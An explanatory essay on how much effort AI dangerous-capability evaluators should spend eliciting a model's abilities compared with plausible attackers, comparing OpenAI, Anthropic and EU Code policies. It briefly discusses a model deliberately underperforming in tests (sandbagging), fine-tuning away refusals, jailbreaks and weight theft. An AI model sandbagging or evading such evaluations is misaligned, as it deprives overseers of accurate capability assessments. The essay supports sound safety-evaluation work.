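# Matching AI Evaluators' Elicitation Budgets to the Resources of Plausible Attackers

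## What an elicitation budget is and why attackers enter into it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into a hospital's network or coaching a novice through work on a pathogen. Developers use these tests to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. A model rarely shows everything it can do at the first request, so evaluators rewrite prompts, add tools, train the model further or let it try again. This work is called elicitation, and an elicitation budget is the computing power, attempts, skilled labour and calendar time that go into it. Attackers can do the same work with their own budgets, and people in the field disagree about how the evaluator's budget should relate to the attacker's.

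### What evaluators do

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their own models. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and outside organisations, such as the research group METR and the private firm Irregular, test them too. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks as safer stand-ins for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do these tasks. If it succeeds, the developer takes an action agreed beforehand, such as holding back the release.

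Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed on a suite of tasks about finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model had a success rate of 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, and it solved none in the top "Elite" class. Whether an attacker could solve an Elite challenge with the same model depends partly on how much more effort the attacker could put in than Irregular did.

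Effort matters this much because the trained model is only one part of what a test measures. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The techniques include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and guides it through a long task. An evaluator who skips these steps may report a lower capability than the model has, which is called under-elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the evaluators elicited it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

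Evaluators do not always want the highest score they can get. Someone testing a customer-service assistant, for example, wants to know how it will perform in ordinary use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines elicitation as bringing out capabilities to the level relevant to what is being tested. In a test for misuse, that level is whatever the attacker could reach, so evaluators have to estimate what attackers could do.

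### The parts of a budget

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) divides an attacker's computing power into deployment-time compute, used while the model works on the target, and adaptation-time compute, used beforehand to improve the model or its scaffold.

Deployment-time compute is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. Evaluators normally cap the number of tokens per task to limit costs, and the cap can determine the result. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A low cap affects long tasks most. For example, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly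 20 hours and that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The number of attempts is a separate choice, since the same tokens can be used for one long run or many short ones. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in fifty is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A real attacker may not get fifty attempts, because a failed intrusion may alert the defenders. Extra attempts are also of little use to an attacker who cannot tell a working answer from a broken one. The benefit depends on the kind of task too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least where the model had to act in an environment that keeps its state from one step to the next.

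Adaptation-time compute goes toward fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), automated searches for better prompts, and trial runs of new scaffolds. An attacker can do this work once and then use the improved system on any number of targets, so spending that seems excessive for one break-in may be reasonable when spread across a campaign.

Skilled labour is harder to count. Someone has to build the scaffold, collect the training examples and recognise a good answer. AISI notes that malicious actors differ widely in computing power, in technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, and in the subject expertise needed to write prompts and judge outputs.

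Calendar time is often the resource an evaluator has least of. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot build scaffolds suited to the model or re-run tests that went wrong. An attacker has no release date to meet and can keep working after the model is public.

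Few evaluators state all of these parts together. A 2024 protocol by METR comes close. It is meant for a small team with a few million dollars and around a month, and it sets the compute budget for each task to at least twice the cost of the human labour the task would need.

### Access is separate from spending

It helps to treat an attacker's access level as a separate variable from budget, because some kinds of access cannot be bought. If a company offers its model only through a chat window, a rich attacker can send more messages than a poor one, but neither can retrain the model. A thief who has copied the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can retrain it on a modest budget.

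Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and lets the user fine-tune the model on data they choose. White-box access is full access to the internals, including the ability to change them.

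Evaluators can have more or less access to a model than an attacker. Many get a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing dangerous requests, that ordinary customers don't get. But an evaluator who can only send queries has less access than an attacker who has stolen the model's weights. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a January 2025 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that testers of safeguards consider each level of access an attacker might have, from a restricted online interface up to the model's code and parameters.

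### From a failed test to a claim of safety

C(b, a) is the capability someone measures on a given set of tasks with budget b, which bundles all the parts above, and access level a. C should not fall as b grows, provided that people spend sensibly. Longer runs sometimes make a model's answers worse, as McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge, but someone who knows this can stop before using the whole budget. C also should not fall as access deepens, since a person with the weights can still just send queries.

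Now suppose that T is the level at which the model becomes dangerous, and that the evaluator finds C(b, a) below T. The tempting conclusion is "we could not make it do this, so the attacker cannot". Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument and note that developers largely rely on it, often without spelling it out. Let the attacker have budget b′ and access a′. The evaluator knows that C(b, a) < T and wants to know that C(b′, a′) < T. This follows if b is at least b′ and a is at least a′, because then

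C(b′, a′) ≤ C(b, a) < T.

If the attacker has the larger budget or deeper access, the first inequality may fail, and the attacker's score could lie on either side of T. The evaluator's budget has to be at least as large as the attacker's in every part. If the evaluator has ten times the attacker's tokens but a tenth of the attacker's months, whether its budget is larger depends on how well tokens can replace months.

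Two more conditions are not in the formula. The evaluator needs skill comparable to the attacker's, because a clumsy team can waste a large budget. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* treats the evaluator's red team as a stand-in for the human adversary and compares the two on labour and skills. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, and its members are probably more skilled. It would not match the whole community that tinkers with a published model. The evaluator also needs suitable proxy tasks, meaning that a model that fails them cannot do the real task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this would not hold if there were an unanticipated route to the same harm, however large the evaluator's budget.

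(There is a further worry that a model might underperform on purpose, which goes by the name of sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues treat it as a separate failure from lack of effort on the evaluator's part.)

The argument can sometimes hold even when the evaluator's budget is smaller than the attacker's. If the score stops rising well before the evaluator's money runs out, extra spending by the attacker may not raise it further. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. But a plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. It may result from a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, and a plateau in tokens doesn't show what a month of fine-tuning would do. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines make a related distinction between failures with an easy fix, which METR calls "spurious", and real limits of the model. In its draft, NIST asks evaluators to account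 for any remaining gap between evaluator and attacker when they interpret the result, for instance by adding a safety margin to the measured score. These conditions are hard to meet, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

### The same model on both sides of the line

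An invented example shows how much can depend on b alone. A developer classifies a model as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 22% of attempts on a set of network-intrusion tasks. At 2 million tokens per attempt, the model succeeds in 5%, and each doubling of the tokens adds 5 percentage points. (This pattern is realistic, since AISI found that each doubling produced roughly the same absolute gain on its cyber tasks.) Tokens cost 20 cents per million.

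| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Verdict at a 22% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | not dangerous |
| 8 million | $1.60 | 15% | not dangerous |
| 32 million | $6.40 | 25% | dangerous |
| 128 million | $25.60 | 35% | dangerous |

The verdict changes from safe to unsafe at about 21 million tokens, or a little over four dollars per attempt. Every row has the same weights, access level, tasks and tester skill. An evaluator who stops at 8 million tokens will report that the model is safe, which is correct for any attacker who also stops there.

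Changing the token budget shifts real measurements by similar amounts. AISI estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens, could complete cyber tasks that take humans roughly 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to roughly 14 hours.

### Two ways to get the budget wrong

If b is too small, the developer gets false reassurance and releases the model with light safeguards. An attacker with more patience or money then finds the capability that the evaluators missed. The developer cannot take back the release of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

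The opposite mistake, giving evaluators far more resources than any plausible attacker has, gets less attention. Suppose the evaluator hires ten specialists for six months, has them fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws, and gets it over the threshold. If the only attacker in the threat model (the stated account of who might cause the harm, and how) is a teenager with a chat subscription, the score may be accurate without showing that this attacker is dangerous. The developer then pays for safeguards, delays the release or withholds the model from people who would have used it for defence. METR's protocol addresses this problem. When a model crosses an early threshold of concern, METR would often have the developer pause and build a better-targeted evaluation before taking expensive action against risks that might not be present.

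Token spending alone will seldom cause this second error, at least at prices like those in the table, because almost anyone can afford $25. Labour, private data and access are more likely causes. The error is also distinct from bad measurement, such as when evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they later report results for, which inflates the score.

The choice of attacker affects the threshold T as well as the budget b. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the same model can pose very different levels of risk for a novice, an expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state, because each starts with different people, tools and materials. A state may get far more out of a model than a novice, yet already have staff who can do most of what the model offers. T is then higher for the state, so an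 evaluator who raises b to a state's level but keeps a threshold meant for novices has mixed two threat models.

There are three competing views on how large b should be. The first is that evaluators should put in at least as much effort as the attackers in the threat model could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) already grades companies against this standard. The second is that the budget should be a set share of what the developer spent on training the model or improving it afterwards. The third is that no evaluator can match a well-funded attacker, so an evaluator's failure to elicit a capability cannot by itself show that such an attacker would fail too.

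## The view that evaluators should match the attackers in the threat model

The matching rule requires evaluators to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the relevant attacker could. In February 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, proposed a version of this rule in its advice to NIST on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It urged NIST to recommend "adversary simulation", in which testers imitate opponents who are well resourced, persistent and highly motivated (IAPS, 2024). OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU have since adopted their own forms of the rule, with differences in wording that matter more than they first seem to.

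### Why the attacker should set the budget

The main argument follows from the inequality in the previous section, which requires the evaluator to have at least the attacker's budget and access. The matching rule meets that condition directly. A round number of tokens, or whatever the team can manage before the launch date, might also meet it by chance, but nobody can tell without comparing that budget with the attacker's resources.

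Matching also helps evaluators spend their budget on the resources each attacker would use. A developer might worry about both a novice who wants to make a known pathogen and a criminal gang that breaks into company networks. The novice needs patient coaching through many steps, so the evaluators should spend their money on long conversations and on people who can judge the advice. The gang can write its own scaffold and run hundreds of attempts in parallel, so the evaluators need engineers and tokens. A single standard budget would probably be wrong for at least one of these tests.

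An auditor could also use the rule. In another invented case, the threat model is a gang of five criminals who will work for six months, spend $200,000 on computing and fine-tune the model through the developer's own service. According to its log, the evaluator used three engineers for three weeks, spent $500,000 on computing and did no fine-tuning. The evaluator spent more on computing, but the gang has deeper access and 30 person-months of labour, compared with the evaluator's two or so. The auditor can report the shortfalls in labour and access, and the developer can fix them or explain why they don't matter.

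The developer can use the same comparison to decide when to stop. Evaluators told to elicit as much as possible have no clear stopping point, since another month of work might always turn up something. Once they have covered what the gang could do, with some allowance for error, more work is relevant only to a stronger attacker, and anyone who wants to continue has to argue that this attacker belongs in the threat model. It is better to argue about that than about how many hours of testing feel like enough, because police and intelligence agencies know something about who the attackers are.

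This approach depends on the threat model, which the developer usually writes. A developer that follows the rule but leaves a capable attacker out of the threat model will get a small budget and a reassuring result.

### Three versions of the rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, covering biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI intends its tests to elicit close to everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract" from a model it is about to release. It promises to test with the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time.

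The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter requires developers who sign the Code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques. They must also "at least" match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario, and match the conditions in which they expect people to use the model. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

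Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses a third wording, committing the company to demonstrate that researchers with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from the model.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The adversary in the threat model | "Realistic attackers" | Misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario |
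| Effort | Approximate what the attacker could extract | Enough to extrapolate to the attacker | At least match the attacker, and at least the state of the art |
| Access | Tailored to what OpenAI expects users to have | Jailbreaks and stolen weights both possible | The version with the fewest safeguards, for the evaluation team |
| Figure for the attacker's budget | None | None | None |

The verbs in the second row set different standards. OpenAI's "approximate" describes an aim, which an evaluator could claim to have met with somewhat fewer resources than the attacker. The Code's "match" is an obligation, at least for developers who have signed it. Anthropic's "extrapolate" allows the evaluator to use fewer resources than the attacker, provided the evaluator can project what the attacker would achieve.

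Extrapolation can work well for some parts of a budget. In the invented example in the previous section, the success rate rose by 5 percentage points with each doubling of tokens. An evaluator who had tested at 2 million and 8 million tokens could have predicted a 25% success rate at 32 million, which is over the threshold, without running the longer tests. Extrapolation is much less reliable when the attacker does something the evaluator has not tried, such as fine-tuning.

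The texts also differ on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If Anthropic could not make the required showing, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and if the scores stay under levels that OpenAI chose beforehand, the committee may conclude that the model is below the threshold. The committee can also ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts or a laboratory study, but it does not have to. Making deep dives optional conflicts somewhat with the aim of matching attackers. Automated tests can include plenty of tokens and attempts, but a skilled attacker would also work out why attempts failed and try something else, and evaluators do that kind of work mostly in deep dives.

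### Which attacker, and with what access

Evaluators can match an attacker's resources only as precisely as the threat model describes the attacker. For biological and chemical weapons, readers can roughly infer the attacker from OpenAI's framework. The lower of its two thresholds, High, concerns help for a "novice" with a basic technical background who wants to make a known agent. One way to reach the upper threshold, Critical, is to enable an expert to develop a dangerous new agent. The High threshold for cybersecurity describes what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, but doesn't specify who would be using it.

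OpenAI adds that it wants to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". This raises the budget, but the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean the most capable person in the group that the threat model describes, in which case the evaluators would imitate an unusually determined novice, or it could mean the most capable of all the attackers that OpenAI expects. In a biological test, the second attacker might have a laboratory and years more training than the first.

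Anthropic was a little more specific. Its evaluators had to judge whether a model would stay below the thresholds unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible" ways of improving it. A footnote defines these as techniques open to a moderately resourced group, which excludes anything that needs a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information. That seems a sensible description of what a criminal gang could use. It fits less well with the same policy's threshold for models that would substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A state programme with an expert team could presumably build custom infrastructure, and it may well hold confidential information.

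OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices about access. OpenAI tailors its elicitation to the access it expects people to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights. It also says that deciding to release weights or open up fine-tuning can require a new assessment. This approach saves evaluators from imitating attacks that nobody will be able to carry out.

But someone who steals the weights has access that the developer did not expect. Anthropic told its evaluators to assume that jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and theft of the weights were possible. They therefore had to test models without safety training, consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting might add, and at a minimum do some basic fine-tuning. OpenAI deals with theft mainly through security, and requires stronger controls for models that reach High capability.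 However, the capability test determines which models count as High, so if evaluators skip fine-tuning because OpenAI is keeping the weights private, they may rate the model too low, and the weights will then not get the protection that would have kept them private.

### The attacker as a floor

The words "at least" appear three times in Appendix 3.2, and they change the role of the attacker. A signatory has to meet a general standard, the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond even accepted best practice. The signatory also has to match the relevant attacker and the expected conditions of use. Writing b for the evaluator's budget again, and treating each requirement as a level of effort, the rule comes to

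b ≥ max(b_art, b_attacker, b_use).

Because the rule takes the largest of the three, adding an attacker to the threat model can raise the required effort but never lower it. If the only attacker is a novice with a chat subscription, the developer still has to match the state of the art in elicitation. If the attacker is an intelligence service with unpublished methods, b_attacker may be larger than b_art, and then even the best public techniques are not enough.

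This prevents a developer from justifying weak testing by choosing a conveniently weak attacker. It also covers harms that involve no attacker. The Code's risks include loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. A pure matching rule would give evaluators no budget for that risk, because there is no misuse actor to match.

The European Commission's guidance on AI agents cites the paragraph of the Code that contains the requirement about conditions of use among the provisions that cover a model's use as an agent. If customers will run a model with a browser, a code editor and a long memory, the evaluator has to supply similar tools. The requirement also matters for misuse. A well-funded company may spend a year building an excellent scaffold and then sell access to it for a small monthly fee, which lets an attacker who could never have built it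 subscribe. An evaluator who matched only the attacker's own resources would overlook the company's labour, which the attacker can now use.

If matching the attackers' resources is only a minimum, evaluators can no longer use the rule to judge when their effort is excessive, which was one of its attractions. Specialists may get help from a model that a novice never could, and their score will then overstate the danger from novices.

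Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by eliciting as well as they know how, recording the scores they reach at smaller budgets along the way, and then using the score at the level of effort that fits each attacker. For tokens and attempts, this adds almost no work, because a long run contains the shorter ones. It is harder for labour, because a team cannot unlearn its expertise to find out how a beginner would have done. Still, treating the attacker's resources as a minimum looks like the better default, because evaluators can discount a score that is too high, but if they stop early they have no data on what more effort would have achieved.

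Anthropic's "widely accessible" standard works more like an upper limit, because the evaluators could leave out techniques that a moderately resourced group couldn't use. OpenAI's framework has elements of both a minimum and an upper limit. Every test uses the best available scaffolds, whoever the attacker is, but the expected level of access limits how far the evaluators go.

### Results that go out of date

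OpenAI set out to capture what the adversary could extract, but it also calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". These statements appear to conflict, because if the evaluators matched the attacker, their score should be an upper bound on what that attacker could get.

The statements are consistent once we account for time. An evaluator can use the scaffolds available in April to match April's attackers. By October, attackers have better scaffolds that other people have published, but the evaluator's score still dates from April. The evaluator's b is fixed on the day of the test, while the attacker's b′ keeps growing for as long as the model is in use. OpenAI says that it takes this uncertainty into account, watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, but it does not say how large an allowance it makes.

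Anthropic tried to account for the delay in its procedure. It included headroom in case someone stole the model in the months after testing, or improved it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service. Evaluators had to forecast informally how much scores would rise from further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation methods were enough to trigger a new round, even if the model had not changed. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it could not estimate their effect more precisely. It described the forecasts as very difficult given the state of research.

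So even a well-matched test expires. That matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw or put behind new safeguards.

### What the newer documents keep

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows where the company's matching rule came from. The first version of the policy, from 2023, included specific numbers, such as requiring evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, reasoning that specific methods may become outdated as research moves on. The changelog lists no change to this requirement in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

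The elicitation clause is missing from the body of version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, so evaluators are no longer instructed to reach the level of a realistic attacker. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a substantially revised policy that the company released in February 2026, which is probably when the clause was removed. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, with the evaluations and other evidence behind its conclusions, and promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

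Anthropic still describes the attackers, in some ways better than before. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument covering individuals and fairly small teams. For novel weapons, the argument should extend to well-resourced and well-staffed groups. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. For models that could automate research, the argument should cover teams backed by top-tier states.

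These descriptions specify which attackers the safety argument covers, but not how hard evaluators should try before concluding that such a team would fail. A reader can infer that evaluators should try about as hard as the team would, and an outside reviewer could hold Anthropic to that, but the company has not committed to it in writing. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

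OpenAI has moved in a similar direction in one document but kept the old clause in another. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, repeats the statement that a one-time elicitation gives a lower bound. It adds that OpenAI applies safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Its risk assessment sections contain no commitment to match an attacker. The omission may mean little, because the document is only a public summary of OpenAI's practices under the EU Code, and OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it.

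Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had begun rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, preliminary evidence about Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The existing framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

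Evaluators who succeed in drawing out a capability have shown that it exists, whether they spent more or less than an attacker would. OpenAI found that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access. The next step is to test at smaller budgets to find out how much less than OpenAI an attacker could spend and still get the same result. The matching rule matters most before a capability has been found, when evaluators want to conclude from a failure that a model is safe.

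### What developers disclose

Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a comparison of eight developers against Appendix 3.2. It listed the elicitation techniques each developer had reported for one recent model. Three had reported some, and the entries for the other five read "Not Mentioned".

| Developer and model | Attempts and limits | Other techniques |
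|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts on long virology tasks; flexible token limits in cyber tests | Scaffolds, tools, new prompts based on past failures, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts on hacking challenges and simulated networks | Tools; also custom post-training, scaffolds and prompting, without details of where |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 in tests for deceptive behaviour | Scaffolds, tools, open-ended conversations |
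| Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok-4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6), Alibaba Cloud (Qwen3-Max) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The comparison covers only what developers disclosed, so a blank entry doesn't prove that a developer did no elicitation. The pattern is still worrying because Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 are open-weight models. Attackers have the deepest access to such models, so a matching rule would require the most from the developers who release them.

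The entries for the other three are mostly lists of techniques. They show, for instance, that the evaluators used a scaffold, but not how good it was or how long someone worked on it. The counts of attempts are more informative, but they are hard to interpret without a specified attacker to compare them with. At the 2% success rate in the earlier example, twelve attempts would produce at least one success only about 22% of the time, compared with 64% for fifty. Twelve attempts may be generous for an intruder who gets a single try, but they are very few for someone who can practise on a private copy of the target software.

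Google DeepMind comes closest to stating a budget. In its tests of AI research ability, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so the evaluators seem to have fixed the total running time and varied how they divided it. That figure covers only the model's working time, not the cost of the engineers, and the test has no obvious outside attacker. No developer in the Future of Life Institute's comparison names the attacker whose effort it matched.

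### Whether anyone can check a rule without numbers

Critics' strongest objection to the matching rule is that OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU Code all make the attacker the standard for evaluators without specifying how many tokens, staff or months the attacker could use. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but does not tie that figure to any attacker. It also contains a numerical profile of the outside hackers against whom developers must protect their weights, but no such profile of the attackers whose elicitation they must match. Without figures for the attacker, a developer can test for a month and claim that a realistic attacker would do the same, and that claim is hard to contradict. The auditor in the invented case above could find two shortfalls only because the threat model gave the gang's size and budget.

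The usual reply is that attackers differ too much for one budget to fit them all. A budget that matches a lone extremist's resources would be far too small for a military programme, and any figure goes out of date as computing gets cheaper and techniques improve. Anthropic made a related point when it declined to set a fixed number of red-teaming hours or a pass mark for testing its safeguards, because the right standard depends on other things, such as how well it monitors users and how fast it can respond to a new jailbreak.

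The reply is correct that no single number can serve for every attacker, but the critics' complaint is broader. The variety of attackers is a reason to have several numbers, and developers have mostly published none. A developer could write down a number for each attacker in its threat model, revise the numbers every year, and report what its evaluators spent against each.

Confidentiality is a better excuse, since a detailed account of what it took to get dangerous help from a model would interest attackers. But signatories to the EU Code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results and strategies, for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They can remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish. The AI Office could therefore check whether evaluators matched the attackers even where the public cannot, but only if developers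 have recorded which attackers they were trying to match.

A goal without a number can also be checked if there is something concrete to compare with. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who get past its safeguards. The goal applied to the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

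This tested safeguards, which is different from drawing out a model's full capability, and Anthropic was grading its own work. But the goal had a named opponent, a deadline and a possibility of failure, and no elicitation clause has all three. The test was feasible because hundreds of people agreed to act as opponents and hand over what they found. Criminal gangs and weapons programmes will not do that, so evaluators trying to match their effort would have to estimate it.

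## The view that the budget should follow the developer's own spending

A developer knows at least roughly what it spent on training a model, so evaluators could set their elicitation budget as a share of that sum. They would then not have to guess at the finances of gangs and weapons programmes, which do not publish accounts. Anthropic adopted such a proportional budget in September 2023 and gave it up about thirteen months later.

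### Anthropic's one-per-cent rule

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. A model belonged at the third level, ASL-3, if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A model could meet either condition immediately or after post-training techniques "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost".

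Anthropic used "post-training" broadly to mean fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering, done with the best techniques it knew of at the time. It also thought that someone could almost certainly fine-tune away a model's refusals for less than 1% of the training cost, so refusal training was probably irrelevant to whether a model reached ASL-3.

Strictly speaking, the 1% was part of a definition, not an instruction to spend. If a model does something dangerous after $10,000 of work, it has crossed the threshold and the evaluators can stop. But to conclude that a model is below the threshold, evaluators have to account for what the full 1% could have achieved, either by spending it or by extrapolating from a smaller effort.

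Anthropic did not repeat the figure in its evaluation protocol. It told evaluators there to use close to their best techniques, so that they would not underestimate what a malicious actor could get out of a stolen model. Anthropic therefore still justified the effort by the threat of an attacker, and used the training cost only to set the amount of effort.

The protocol required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Evaluators also had to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. They set warning thresholds to trigger early, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

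An appendix on autonomy tests added a spending limit that did not depend on training cost. Evaluators could spend about $1,000 per attempt on running the model, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time, and the model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. For the appendix's five sample tasks, that comes to at most 5 × 10 × $1,000 = $50,000, which is 1% of the cost of a $5 million model and 0.05% of the cost of a $100 million one.

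In October 2024, Anthropic switched to the matching rule to keep its policy from going out of date. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It did not say whether 1% had been too much or too little.

Nobody seems to have published a successor that names a share of total training cost or of post-training spending. Later proposals mostly return to basing the budget on the attacker. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the amount of elicitation on what a motivated bad actor would do, and leaves the right amount of effort as an open question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that one company specify how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning, but would compare the figure with attackers' resources rather than the company's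 training bill.

The case for proportional budgets therefore has to draw on evidence and arguments that people mostly put forward for other purposes.

### What the developer's own work reveals

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about getting results from its own model. It employs the people who built the model and has a strong commercial reason to make it perform well. If outsiders rarely get much better results than the developer does, the developer's effort is a sensible standard for an evaluation.

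There is some evidence that, in the early days of GPT-4, outsiders rarely got the model to do things evaluators had thought it couldn't. In a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's co-founder said that GPT-4 had improved a good deal, but through OpenAI's continued post-training and not because somebody had found one brilliant prompt. Before the model's release, METR had forecast how quickly the public would get it to do things that METR had thought it couldn't. The number of such surprises was at the low end of the forecast.

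This evidence is now old and covers only one model. AISI's more recent results on token budgets show that outsiders can get large gains just by running a model for longer. Still, Barnes's account fits the idea that sustained work by skilled people matters more than lucky tricks, and developers do more of that work than anyone.

Product work also shows which failures further effort can fix. When METR tested an early GPT-4, it could not fine-tune the model, which often referred to text that wasn't there. The evaluators guessed that fine-tuning would fix this, so they corrected the mistake by hand to see where the model would fail next. Barnes told Filan that the problem had since generally disappeared. Similarly, a person operated the web browser on the model's instructions, because METR expected developers to build proper browsing tools soon.

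The developer's work is a good guide to a model's best performance only on tasks that resemble the developer's products. Barnes expected a model to perform roughly at its best when helping a user debug, but not necessarily on a long task that looked nefarious. Suppose a developer has spent $20 million on making its model good at programming and nothing on making it good at planning break-ins. The break-in scores then show only what the model can do without that investment. To find out how dangerous the model could become with it, evaluators would need a budget comparable to what the developer spends on a single skill.

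The best argument for tying the budget to post-training spending instead of the whole training cost is probably that an attacker would be doing the same kind of work as post-training. The initial training run mostly builds general ability, while developers spend on post-training to add particular skills.

### When the developer is the user

For some risks, the developer is the actor whose effort matters. The clearest case is automated AI research, where the worry is that a model could speed up AI development so much that nobody has time to deal with the consequences. The developer's own staff are the people most likely to use a model this way.

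In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or that could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that this growth had averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024. It set the acceleration test at two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a thousandfold (35²). According to GovAI, the February 2026 version of the policy keeps only the acceleration test.

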